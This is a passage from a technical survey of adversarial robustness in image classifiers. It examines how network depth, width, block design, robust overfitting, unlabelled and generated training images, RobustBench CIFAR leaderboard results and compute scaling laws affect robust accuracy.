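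Xie and Yuille found that going from 152 to 338 layers raised robust accuracy by 2.4 points under adversarial training, but raised accuracy by only 0.5 points under standard training. They concluded that networks considered deep for ordinary classification are still shallow for adversarial training. Part of the difference comes from the starting points, because a ResNet-152 with standard training already gets 78.9% right and has fewer errors left to remove. The extra layers removed about 2.4% of the remaining errors under standard training and 4.2% under adversarial training. By this measure, the benefit of depth is less than twice as large under adversarial training, rather than about five times as large.

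### Width can reduce stability

The slight fall in the share of surviving images between Mądry and colleagues' two networks turned out to be a regular pattern. *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) splits robust accuracy into two parts. A network is robust on an image if it classifies the clean image correctly and no allowed alteration changes its answer. The paper calls the share of images that meet the second condition, whether the answer is right or wrong, the network's perturbation stability. A network that always predicts the same class, as the small MNIST networks did, has perfect stability but is useless.

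Adversarial training rewards both parts, and a weight λ sets the balance:

loss = L(x) + λ · [ the maximum over allowed δ of L(x + δ) − L(x) ]

The first term is the loss on the clean image, and the bracketed term is the extra loss an attacker can cause. When λ = 1, the clean loss cancels, leaving the formula Mądry and colleagues used. TRADES uses a different measure of change in the bracket, and its weight β corresponds to λ.

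Wu and colleagues trained WideResNets with 34 layers at widths 1, 5 and 10 on CIFAR-10, using TRADES with six values of λ, and ran each setting three times. They measured robust accuracy with 20-step PGD at 8/255. The table gives the results at λ = 6 (the value from the original TRADES paper) and at the best λ for each width.

| Width | λ | Clean accuracy | Perturbation stability | Robust accuracy |
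|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.3% | 69.3% | 47.8% |
| 1 | 9 (best) | 73.8% | 71.9% | 48.0% |
| 5 | 6 | 84.4% | 68.3% | 54.5% |
| 5 | 12 (best) | 81.6% | 72.0% | 55.6% |
| 10 | 6 | 84.9% | 67.3% | 54.2% |
| 10 | 18 (best) | 82.2% | 72.0% | 56.4% |

At a fixed λ, wider networks are more accurate on clean images and less stable. From width 5 to width 10 at λ = 6, the two effects roughly cancel. Robust accuracy drops by 0.3 points, which is within the spread between runs and so doesn't establish that width hurts. The figures do show that the best λ grows with width. Researchers had often saved compute by tuning λ on a small network and reusing it on a large one, which understated how robust the large network could be.

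Mądry and colleagues probably saw so little benefit from width because they used λ = 1 for every width. When Wu and colleagues used the same loss, with λ = 1, going from width 1 to width 10 gained 2.1 points, as in the older experiment. With the best λ for each width, the gain was 6.5 points, and the best λ for width 10 was the largest they tried. With TRADES, the gain was 8.4 points, but most of it came before width 5. Doubling the width from 5 to 10, which about quadruples the number of weights, added only 0.8 points.

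A larger λ helps less under attacks other than PGD. Raising λ from 6 to 18 increased the widest network's robust accuracy by 2.1 points under PGD, but by 1.4 under FAB and 0.6 under an attack that targets the gap between class scores. Under AutoAttack, a retuned WideResNet-34-10 reached 54.73% robust accuracy, compared with 53.08% for the original TRADES network of the same size.

Wu and colleagues attributed the fall in stability to a larger local Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope of the loss anywhere inside the allowed box. An attacker can raise the loss by at most ε times this slope. They proved that in a fully connected network of width m and depth H, the slope is at most of order √(mH), so making a network ten times wider could make the loss about three times as steep. The proof holds for very wide networks whose weights stay close to their starting values, and it gives only an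 upper bound on the slope. In measurements during training on CIFAR-10, however, wider WideResNets did have steeper losses.

Wu and colleagues also proposed a way to choose λ with less compute. They tuned λ on a very thin network, recorded the ratio between its two loss terms, and then adjusted λ while training the wide network to keep that ratio. For WideResNet-34-10, λ settled at 16.4 and robust accuracy was 56.46%, the same as with a full search. The method took 50 GPU hours instead of 192.

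### Which layers to enlarge

Width and depth can vary within a network. A WideResNet for CIFAR-10 has three stages, each with several blocks of layers. From one stage to the next, the height and width of the feature maps halve and the number of channels doubles. In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) started from WideResNet-34-10, which has five blocks in each stage, and trained networks with all 125 combinations of 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks in each stage. They used standard PGD training and tested with 20-step PGD at 8/255.

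Networks with more weights were not reliably more robust. Some networks with about 20 million weights were more robust than networks with over 80 million, and scores among the networks near 20 million differed by about six points. The five most robust networks all had only one or three blocks in the last stage. The best had nine, seven and one blocks in its three stages and half the weights of the standard network, which ranked 45th. Picking the top five of 125 networks favours runs that scored well by chance, but a separate test supports the pattern. When Huang, Wang and colleagues changed one stage at a time, removing blocks from either of the first two stages lowered robustness, and removing them from the last stage raised it.

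The saving in compute is smaller than the saving in weights. Blocks in the last stage hold most of the weights because they have the most channels, but they work on the smallest feature maps, so a block takes about the same compute in any stage. The best network has 17 blocks and the standard one has 15, so the best network takes slightly more compute to run. Narrowing the last stage from width 10 to width 4 saves roughly a quarter of the compute, by the same reasoning. It gave about the same robust accuracy as the best depth setting, around 54%, with 17 million weights.

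Huang, Wang and colleagues explained these results by a trade-off. A network needs capacity to fit attacked images, but each added layer or channel raises an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant. The bound is a product over layers, so it grows exponentially with depth. The experiments are better evidence than this theory, which assumes random weights and, taken alone, wrongly implies that the smallest network is the most robust.

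Researchers still disagreed about how depth and width affect robustness. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, list one group that found deeper networks better, another that found no clear relation with either, and a third whose theory favoured width. They trained more than 1,200 networks and compared them at equal FLOPs. Deep, narrow networks were more robust than shallow, wide ones, and the best ratio of depth to width was 7 to 3. WideResNet-28-10 has four blocks per stage and a width of 10, so by this rule it is far too wide for its depth. Networks scaled by their rule had robust accuracy about two percentage points higher than standard WideResNets, with about half the weights.

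The design of the block mattered too. Huang, Lu and colleagues kept a network of about 267 million weights at nearly constant size and changed only how its blocks were built:

| Block design | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Basic block | 85.5% | 56.8% |
| Bottleneck, which squeezes the channels before the main convolution | 85.5% | 57.5% |
| Bottleneck with the convolution split into parallel and chained parts | 86.3% | 59.5% |
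| The same, with a channel-rescaling module | 86.6% | 60.5% |

The total gain of 3.7 points is close to what Xie and Yuille got from quadrupling depth on ImageNet, although the two settings are too different for a strict comparison. Using the new block, the scaling rule and a longer training recipe, Huang, Lu and colleagues reached 61.1% under AutoAttack without extra data, which was a record for that setting, and 63.7% with 500,000 extra images. By April 2026, the leading models on RobustBench, which were trained on far more images, scored about ten points above the 63.7%.

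The evidence on squeeze-and-excitation, a module that rescales channels, is less settled. The standard module improves most undefended networks, but Huang, Lu and colleagues found that it lowers robustness in adversarial training. They added a connection that bypasses the module and reported consistent gains. In *Robust Principles* (2023), Peng and colleagues argued that this connection is unnecessary and that the problem is the module's reduction ratio, which sets how strongly it compresses channels. Robustness falls as this ratio rises. They also replaced the fixed depth-to-width ratio with a flexible rule for networks with any number of stages, since ImageNet ResNets usually have four, and tested it on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The finding that a network's shape affects robustness at a fixed size is safer to rely on than any particular ratio. Both groups' rules are for convolutional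 networks, not the transformers used in later ImageNet work.

### Robust overfitting

The wide network of Mądry and colleagues fitted its attacked training images almost perfectly but still failed on most attacked test images. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020), Rice and colleagues found that, after a certain point in adversarial training, the robust loss on training images keeps falling while the robust loss on test images rises, which is called robust overfitting. In standard training, a large network can usually keep training long after it fits its data without much harm.

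The effect is large enough to distort comparisons between methods. For a CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ2 attacks of size 128/255, Rice and colleagues cut the robust test error from 31.1% to 28.4% by keeping a version of the network from earlier in training. Plain PGD training with early stopping matched the best methods of the time. The effect may also distort older results on capacity, because a larger network that trains to the end has more opportunity to overfit than a small one that never fits its training set. The 2.1-point gain from width that Mądry and colleagues measured may be too low for this reason, as well as because of the choice of λ.

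Robust overfitting was mild at a perturbation budget of 2/255 and worse at larger budgets, up to 8/255, in the CIFAR-10 experiments in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025). Wu and colleagues found that the decline in robust accuracy later in training comes mainly from falling stability, not from worse classification of clean images. This agrees with their finding that wider networks were less stable.

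Overfitting is a good explanation for why extra capacity helps less and less on CIFAR-10. Once a network correctly classifies attacked versions of all 50,000 training images, additional weights can't improve the fit much, but they can help the network memorise details that don't carry over to new images. The ResNets that Xie and Yuille trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs were far from that point, which would explain why their robust accuracy kept rising with depth.

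Theory also supports the view that data is the bottleneck. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that, even for simple artificial data, learning a robust classifier can take far more samples than learning an accurate one. The gap holds for every training algorithm and every type of model, so in that setting a larger network can't make up for missing samples. Real photographs are more complex, but experiments on altered versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10 in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) agree with the theory. Across training sets ranging from 1,000 images to the full set, the number of images affected robust accuracy more than network width did. On most of the MNIST versions, larger training sets lowered robust accuracy on training images and raised it on test images, as expected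 if the small sets had led to overfitting. However, the CIFAR-10 networks were at most four times the basic width, so the result may not hold for very wide ones.

Researchers now routinely use early stopping, weight averaging and data augmentation to limit robust overfitting. These remedies work only in part, and the review of earlier work in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still counts robust overfitting as a central failure of adversarial training. According to the same review, robust accuracy depends much more on capacity than clean accuracy does, so the original claim of Mądry and colleagues has held up, provided there are enough training images to make use of the added capacity. Consistent with this, when Wu and colleagues added unlabelled images to the CIFAR-10 training set, doubling the width of a WideResNet-28-10 raised its robust accuracy under AutoAttack from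 60.02% to 61.84%.

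## The CIFAR-10 leaderboard: larger networks and more training images

The organisers of RobustBench test every CIFAR-10 defence with AutoAttack at 8/255, so the leaderboard also serves as a history of the field. The network of Mądry and colleagues, from 2018, scores 44.04%. In the copy of April 2026, the highest score that has survived every known attack is 73.71%, from Bartoldson and colleagues. Networks and training sets both grew over those years, and researchers changed the training recipe as well. These are the main steps:

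| Year | Main change | Network | Added training images | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | PGD training | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES loss | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Unlabelled photographs | WideResNet-28-10 | 500,000 photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Larger network, tuned recipe | WideResNet-70-16 | Photographs | 91.10% | 65.88% |
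| 2021 | Data augmentation | WideResNet-70-16 | Photographs | 92.23% | 66.58% |
| 2023 | Better generative model | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2023 | Redesigned network | Modified WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | Size and data chosen with scaling laws | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million generated | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Robust accuracy rose by almost 22 points up to October 2020 and by about eight points after that. The leaderboard has no entries from 2025 or 2026. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026), a study of the leaderboard, also found no model newer than 2024.

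The increase from 44.04% to 53.08% did not come from scale, since both networks are WideResNet-34-10s trained on the same 50,000 images. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained more than 150 robust networks to measure what each part of the recipe contributes. Their baseline, a WideResNet-28-10 with plain PGD training and early stopping, reached 50.80%, almost seven points above the larger network of Mądry and colleagues.

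Network size accounts for about half of the gain from 59.53% to 65.88%. Gowal and colleagues reached 62.80% on a WideResNet-28-10, the size used for the 59.53% entry, by combining TRADES with weight averaging, a smoother activation function and a larger share of added photographs in each batch. Using the same recipe on a WideResNet-70-16 added the remaining three points.

### Half a million unlabelled photographs

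Because robust learning can need far more samples, as Schmidt and colleagues had proved, researchers looked for more pictures like those in CIFAR-10. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carmon and colleagues took them from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of small web pictures. Their method has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary, undefended classifier on CIFAR-10.
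2. Remove copies of CIFAR-10 test images from the web collection and score the remaining pictures with the classifier.
3. Keep the 50,000 highest-scoring pictures for each of the ten classes, with the classifier's predictions as their labels.
4. Run adversarial training on batches that are half CIFAR-10 and half web pictures.

An undefended classifier can do the labelling because nobody has attacked the web pictures. It only has to be accurate on ordinary images.

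Gowal and colleagues found that the extra photographs raised the robust accuracy of a WideResNet-28-10 from 50.80% to 58.41% with plain PGD training and from 51.91% to 59.45% with TRADES. These gains of about 7.5 points include the effect of longer training, which the extra images made worthwhile.

Adding more images did not always improve robustness. When Gowal and colleagues rebuilt the collection with their own classifier, robust accuracy was 57.29% with 200,000 images, 59.12% with 500,000 and 58.89% with a million. They attribute this to the selection method, because each larger set includes images with lower scores, which are less likely to belong to any CIFAR-10 class. The 0.23-point drop is within the spread between runs, so it doesn't show that the extra half million images did harm. The million-image set also gained 1.32 points when CIFAR-10 images made up 30% of each batch instead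 of half. The rebuilt set of 500,000 gave 0.71 points more than the original set of the same size, so image quality mattered too.

The photographs delayed robust overfitting but did not prevent it. Without them, doubling the training from 200 to 400 epochs (counting every 50,000 images as one epoch) lowered robust accuracy by 0.64 points. With them, robust accuracy was highest at 400 epochs and 1.43 points lower at 800.

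### Generated images

The creators of 80 Million Tiny Images later withdrew the collection because it contained offensive pictures. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) replaced the photographs with images generated by DDPM, a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into pictures in many small steps. DDPM was trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. An undefended classifier with 95.68% accuracy labelled the generated images, and adversarial training then used a mixture of these and real images.

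Gowal and colleagues argue that the generated images help because they fill gaps between the original training images, even though the generator learned only from images the classifier could already use. To check this, they found each new image's nearest neighbour in the feature space of another network. For mixup, a common augmentation that blends pairs of pictures, the nearest neighbour was a training image 90% of the time. For DDPM images it was a training image 29% of the time, a test image 29% of the time and another generated image otherwise. So the DDPM images lie about as close to unseen pictures as to the ones the generator learned from. For each new image, adversarial training can require the robust network to keep the undefended classifier's label under every allowed perturbation.

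Even very poor images help a little. Gowal and colleagues fitted a simple bell-shaped distribution to the pixel values of each class and drew a million images from it. The results were blurry smears of colour, but a WideResNet-28-10 improved by 0.93 points when these made up 20% of each batch. Images from real generative models gave more. The table includes each generator's FID, a measure of the distance between generated and real images, where lower is better:

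| Source of one million added images | FID | Robust accuracy, WideResNet-28-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.44% |
| Bell-shaped distribution for each class | 117.62 | 55.37% |
| VDVAE | 26.44 | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 58.17% |
| DDPM | 3.15 | 60.73% |

StyleGAN2 has a lower FID than DDPM, but training on its images gives robust accuracy 2.6 points lower. Gowal and colleagues suspect that StyleGAN2 slightly memorises its training images. Another of their experiments, in which they trained networks on generated images alone, shows that variety matters at least as much as realism. Under attack, a network trained on BigGAN images classified about 95% of new BigGAN images correctly but only 43.34% of CIFAR-10 test images. A network trained on DDPM images reached 58.43% on the CIFAR-10 test, four points more than a network trained on the real images alone.

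A good generator also reduces overfitting. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) compared three generators without weight averaging, and only DDPM's samples prevented robust overfitting. Its companion paper, *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021), reached 60.07% without added images by combining weight averaging with augmentations that cut and paste parts of pictures. RobustBench doesn't list that result or the 61.1% that Huang, Lu and colleagues reported in the same setting. Its best entry without added images scores 58.09%, more than 15 points below the leader.

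### Better images and more of them

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, kept almost the same training method but replaced DDPM with EDM, a newer diffusion model. EDM had an FID of 1.97, compared with 3.17 for DDPM, although people can't see the difference between their images. With one million generated images and the same batch size and number of epochs, the robust accuracy of a WideResNet-28-10 rose from 60.73% to 63.96%. A shorter run of 400 epochs reached 63.35%, which matches what Gowal and colleagues got with 100 million DDPM images and 2,000 epochs.

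The generator may not account for all of the improvement. The DDPM method used a classifier to predict the label of each generated image, whereas Wang and colleagues specified the class when generating each image with EDM.

Models given more images are usually also trained for longer, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Wang and colleagues count 50,000 images as one epoch regardless of the size of the generated set. Their WideResNet-70-16 with one million generated images trained for 400 epochs, or 20 million images, 70% of them generated, so it trained on each generated image about 14 times on average. The version with 50 million generated images trained for 2,000 epochs, with 80% of the images generated, and trained on each one fewer than two times on average. Robust accuracy rose from 65.54% to 70.69%, but the second run also processed five times as many images.

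Runs with the smaller WideResNet-28-10 suggest that most of the gain came from the new images. Doubling the training from 400 to 800 epochs on the same million images raised robust accuracy by only 0.6 points. Doubling it again while raising the number of generated images to 50 million added another 3.2 points. The batch size also doubled at each step, so these runs don't isolate the effects of training length and image count. The benefits of longer training and more images probably depend on each other, because a network gains little from further training once it has seen each image many times, and extra images help little if training stops before the network has seen most of them.

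### The effect of network size at a fixed recipe

Several papers trained networks of different sizes in the same way. WideResNet-28-10 has 36 million weights, WideResNet-34-20 has 186 million and WideResNet-70-16 has 267 million. ResNet-18 is much smaller.

| Study | Added images | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-34-20 | WideResNet-70-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | None | – | – | 56.86% | 57.20% |
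| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | None | 50.64% | 54.44% | – | 57.14% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | Photographs | – | 62.80% | – | 65.88% |
| *Fixing Data Augmentation* | 1 million from DDPM | 56.66% | 60.75% | – | 64.25% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | 1 million from DDPM | – | 60.73% | – | 63.62% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | 100 million from DDPM | 58.63% | 63.44% | – | 66.11% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 million from EDM | – | 63.35% | – | 65.54% |

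The 2021 figures without added images come from a slightly stronger set of attacks than AutoAttack, which changes the scores by about a tenth of a point. The 57.14% in that row appears to belong to the WideResNet-70-16 from the 2020 study, so the training recipe may differ slightly within the row.

In the 2020 results, the larger network gains 0.34 points without added images and more than three with added photographs. This does not necessarily mean that larger networks help only when there is enough data, because the two comparisons cover different ranges of size. WideResNet-70-16 has 1.4 times as many weights as WideResNet-34-20, the smaller network in the first comparison, and 7.4 times as many as WideResNet-28-10, the smaller network in the second.

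Going from WideResNet-28-10 to WideResNet-70-16 raises robust accuracy by 2.2 to 3.5 points in every row that has both networks, or roughly one point for each doubling of the number of weights. The gain is 2.7 points both with no added images and with 100 million. Gowal and colleagues also trained twelve sizes of WideResNet with plain PGD training. Going from WideResNet-28-10 to WideResNet-46-20, which has about as many weights as WideResNet-70-16, raised robust accuracy by 2.4 points without added photographs and 2.7 with them. Accuracy fell slightly at some of the steps in between, as expected when runs differ by a few tenths of a point.

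With early stopping and weight averaging to limit overfitting, extra capacity helped about as much on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images as on many millions, so large networks can be useful even on the smaller set. The gain shrinks at the largest sizes. In the *Fixing Data Augmentation* series, a WideResNet-106-16 scored only 0.39 points more than the WideResNet-70-16, although it is about one and a half times the size.

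In these results, adding training images helps more than enlarging the network. A million DDPM images raise the robust accuracy of a WideResNet-28-10 by 6.3 points, about twice the gain from making the network seven times larger. The ResNet-18 trained on 100 million generated images beats the WideResNet-70-16 trained on CIFAR-10 alone, by 58.5% to 57.1%. Going from one million to 100 million images adds less, about 2.5 to 2.7 points, which includes the effect of five times more training.

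Larger networks seem better at learning from poor images. Gowal and colleagues tested this in an artificial setting, with BigGAN images in place of real photographs. They trained on a mixture of 99% blurry images and 1% BigGAN images from all ten classes. The WideResNet-70-16 was 17 points more robust than the ResNet-18, a much larger gap than when the training images were good. A similar pattern appeared on ImageNet, where adding five million generated images raised robust accuracy at 4/255 from 44.44% to 45.30% for a ResNet-152, but only from 42.57% to 42.75% for a ResNet-50. Both gains are small, perhaps because ImageNet already has more than a million photographs.

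By these comparisons, network size probably explains only about four of the nearly 30 points between the first and last rows of the leaderboard's history. Added images and changes to the training recipe explain most of the rest. The split is rough because each change's effect depends on which others are already in place.

### CIFAR-100

CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but divides them among 100 classes, so each class has 500 examples instead of 5,000. The highest robust accuracy listed for CIFAR-100 on RobustBench in April 2026 was 42.67%, for the WideResNet-70-16 that Wang and colleagues trained with 50 million generated images. The same recipe gave 70.69% on CIFAR-10.

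Part of this difference arises because CIFAR-100 is harder to classify. The network gets 75.22% of unaltered CIFAR-100 images right, compared with 93.25% on CIFAR-10. Attacks also do more damage on CIFAR-100. Under attack, the network still correctly classifies 57% of the CIFAR-100 images it gets right when clean, compared with about 76% on CIFAR-10. With 99 wrong classes to choose from instead of 9, an attacker probably finds a nearby one more easily.

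Size and data help on CIFAR-100 by similar amounts, measured in points:

| Added images | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-70-16 |
|---|---|---|
| None (Gowal and colleagues, 2020) | – | 30.03% |
| Photographs (Gowal and colleagues, 2020) | – | 36.88% |
| 1 million from DDPM (Gowal and colleagues, 2021) | 30.81% | 33.49% |
| 1 million from EDM (Wang and colleagues) | 35.65% | 38.69% |
| 50 million from EDM (Wang and colleagues) | 38.83% | 42.67% |

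With a million images, the larger network gains about three points, as on CIFAR-10. Replacing DDPM images with EDM images helps more here, adding about five points for both networks, compared with two or three on CIFAR-10. Labeling errors may explain the difference, because a classifier has to label the DDPM images and makes more mistakes with 100 classes than with ten, while EDM images don't need a classifier to label them. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

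CIFAR-100 also has no training run as large as the CIFAR-10 leader's, because Bartoldson and colleagues did not train on it. Their method would probably raise the CIFAR-100 record.

### Leads of one or two points

The MeanSparse network scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but lower under an adapted attack. MeanSparse removes small variations of a network's internal features around their average. This operation has flat regions where the gradient gives an attacker little information. The adapted attack, BPDA, replaces the operation with a smooth substitute when computing gradients.

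RobustBench lists three MeanSparse networks on the two CIFAR datasets, and the same thing happened to all of them:

| Base network | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Modified WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

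Each time, AutoAttack showed a gain of one to two points, but under the adapted attack the network was less robust than the one it was meant to improve. The ranking can still mislead people who read only the AutoAttack column. Bunzel, for example, calls the 75.28% network the most robust on CIFAR-10.

Small leads can also be due to chance. The test set has 10,000 images, so a tenth of a point is ten images. When Wang and colleagues trained the same WideResNet-28-10 five times, robust accuracy varied by about 0.12 points around its mean, and in ten runs by Gowal and colleagues it varied by 0.39. The redesigned network in fourth place leads the ordinary WideResNet-70-16 in fifth by 0.38 points, which is too little to establish that its design is better.

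In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues trained vision transformers with TRADES on the 50 million EDM images of Wang and colleagues. They report 44.07% on CIFAR-100 and 74.97% on CIFAR-10, which is 1.26 points above the CIFAR-10 leader, Bartoldson and colleagues, although one of their tables gives 74.94% for the same network. They ran AutoAttack themselves, and neither network was on the April 2026 leaderboards. The result is plausible because a standard transformer contains no operation like MeanSparse that would obviously mislead AutoAttack, but it still needs an independent test.

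Their experiments also separate size from training time:

| Network | Weights | Epochs | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

On their hardware, each training step took a little over three times as long for the larger network as for the smaller. The two middle rows therefore took about the same computing time, and the smaller network, which trained for longer, scored slightly higher. The last run took about 16 times as much computing time as the first and scored 3.7 points higher. The 85-million-weight transformer also scored slightly higher than the WideResNet-70-16 of Wang and colleagues (71.31% against 70.69%), with the same generated images and number of epochs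 but a third of the weights. Weight count is a poor guide to robustness across different kinds of network. Wu, Song and colleagues compared settings such as the TRADES weight β by their accuracy on the test set, which may have raised their scores by a few tenths of a point.

### The loss of clean accuracy

Robustness papers usually compare a new defence with older defences, so readers rarely learn how much accuracy it loses on ordinary ("clean") images compared with an undefended network. Bunzel calculated this loss for 98 CIFAR-10 defences on RobustBench, using published accuracies of undefended networks. The defences average 87.49% clean accuracy, 12.01 points below the best undefended model, at 99.50%.

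Much of that gap comes from comparing old convolutional networks with the best modern ones. Compared with undefended networks of the same or a similar design, the average loss is 7.59 points. For more than half of the defences, Bunzel found no published figure for the exact design and used the figure for a related design, such as WideResNet-40-8 in place of WideResNet-70-16. The average loss for the 41 exact matches is almost the same, at 7.92 points.

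The ten most robust networks lose less accuracy on clean images, 5.85 points compared with the best undefended model, but they still make far more mistakes than it does. The network of Bartoldson and colleagues misclassifies 632 of the 10,000 clean test images, while the best undefended model misclassifies 50. A combination of a robust network and an ordinary one has the smallest loss on the list, 4.27 points.

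On CIFAR-100, the average loss is 29.47 points compared with the best undefended model and 17.47 points compared with similar designs. The second figure is less certain because only ten of the 38 defences have an exact match. For those ten, the loss is 13.96 points.

Comparing the best defences with undefended networks of similar design may understate how much accuracy networks lose when they are made robust. The undefended networks mostly trained on the CIFAR images alone, while the defences also had tens or hundreds of millions of generated images. An undefended network might score higher with the same extra images.

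Clean accuracy has risen along with robust accuracy, and again data did more than network size. In the 2020 study by Gowal and colleagues, adding photographs to the training set raised the clean accuracy of a WideResNet-70-16 from 85.29% to 91.10%. When both networks were trained with the photographs, going from WideResNet-28-10 to WideResNet-70-16 added 1.6 points. Better generated images brought the larger network to 93.25%, and the longest training run of Wu, Song and colleagues reached 95.76%, slightly above the 95.34% that Bunzel uses for an undefended WideResNet-40-8.

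## Power-law fits to compute and to dataset size

The leaderboard's history doesn't show how much more compute or data another point of robust accuracy would take, so researchers estimate this by training many networks with different amounts of each and fitting a formula, called a scaling law, to the scores. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) did this for training compute on CIFAR-10.

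### 320 networks, one for each recipe

They trained one network for every combination of six choices:

- a WideResNet-28-10, 34-10, 34-20 or 70-16, which take between 10.5 and 77.6 billion FLOPs for a forward pass;
- the plain PGD loss or TRADES;
- ReLU, the usual activation function, or the smoother GELU;
- 1, 2, 5, 7 or 10 attack steps during training;
- 100 epochs, or 400 epochs with weight averaging;
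- CIFAR-10 alone, or with the million DDPM images that Gowal and colleagues released in 2021.

These multiply to 320 networks, which took more than 10,000 GPU hours. The most expensive runs used roughly 100 times as much compute as the cheapest. Debenedetti and colleagues divided this range into 19 equal bins and kept only the run with the highest AutoAttack accuracy in each bin, because they wanted the best result that a given budget can buy. They then fitted a power law to the 19 winners:

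accuracy = C × FLOPs^α

Taking logarithms of both sides turns the power law into a straight line with slope α. The fit gave α = 0.01 and C = 50.86, with an R² of 0.76, so the line accounts for about three quarters of the variation among the 19 scores. C depends on the unit for FLOPs, which the paper doesn't state, but the relative change in score from multiplying the compute budget by a given factor depends only on α.

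### What an exponent of 0.01 means

The best of the 320 networks scored 60.14%. With ten times the compute, the formula multiplies that score by 10^0.01, or 1.023, and predicts 61.5%, a gain of 1.4 points.

The paper gives the exponent to only two decimals, so the fitted value could lie anywhere between 0.005 and 0.015. This hardly matters for a tenfold budget, but it matters enormously for anything further away:

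| Exponent | Gain from ten times the compute | Extra compute needed to reach 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.7 points | 15 trillion times |
| 0.010 | 1.4 points | 4 million times |
| 0.015 | 2.1 points | 25,000 times |

The last column shows that under any of these exponents, a larger budget alone won't get the recipes in this grid to 70%, but it isn't a forecast.

Debenedetti and colleagues also sampled GPU power draw during training and converted it into electricity cost and carbon emissions, at 12 cents and 566 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour. Both follow a power law in compute with an exponent of 0.95 and an R² of 0.95, so ten times the compute uses about nine times as much electricity. The exponents have to match because both quantities are the same energy use multiplied by a constant. The carbon fit therefore adds little about robustness, except that emissions and electricity cost grow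 almost in proportion to compute while accuracy barely changes.

### Which choices mattered, and a score nobody could match

To see which parts of a recipe most affect robustness, Debenedetti and colleagues trained 50 small decision trees to predict a network's AutoAttack accuracy from its settings. The trees learned from 70% of the runs and predicted the remaining 30% well. This prediction is relatively easy because most held-out recipes in a full grid have neighbours that differ in only one setting. The most informative settings were the added images, the loss and the number of weights.

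The choice of loss and the use of weight averaging made a large difference to the score when no images were added. Adding the images made these choices matter less and network size matter more. Every run with weight averaging trained for 400 epochs instead of 100, so the grid can't separate the effect of averaging from that of longer training.

The grid includes a recipe for which Gowal and colleagues reported about 63.6% in 2021. It trains a WideResNet-70-16 with GELU, using ten-step TRADES, 400 epochs, weight averaging and a million DDPM images. Debenedetti and colleagues reached 59.92% with this recipe, using training code they wrote from scratch. They compared their code with the published code and settings but didn't find the cause of the gap. They suspect that such recipes depend on fragile details, but an unnoticed error in their code would explain the gap just as well. Wang and colleagues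 got 65.54% from a similar recipe with better images, so more than one group has scored well above 60%.

The shortfall probably flattened the fit, because this recipe uses the most compute in the grid. Over a hundredfold range of compute, an exponent of 0.01 means a rise from, say, 57.4% to 60.1%. If the top run had reached 63.6% and the low-compute runs had not changed, the exponent would have been about 0.02. Chance also affects the fit, since each recipe was run only once and picking the best run in each bin favours lucky runs.

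A more basic limit is that the grid includes only one set of synthetic images. The 70.69% network of Wang and colleagues had 50 million better images and trained for 2,000 epochs, five times as many as the longest runs in the grid. The formula predicts a gain of only one point from that increase in epochs. The fit describes the effect of compute when the data stays the same, and Bartoldson and colleagues later used separate terms for network size, amount of data and data quality.

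### A formula without a ceiling

A pure power law can't be right for a percentage, because it has no upper limit. Starting from the best network in the grid, the formula passes 100% once compute has grown by a factor of about 10²², which is too large to test. The curve has the wrong shape well before that. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies accuracy by 1.023, which adds 1.4 points at 60% and 2.1 points at 90%, so the predicted gains get larger as accuracy nears its maximum, where a real curve has to flatten.

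The usual repair is to model the error instead of the accuracy and to add a constant:

error = a + b · x^(−c)

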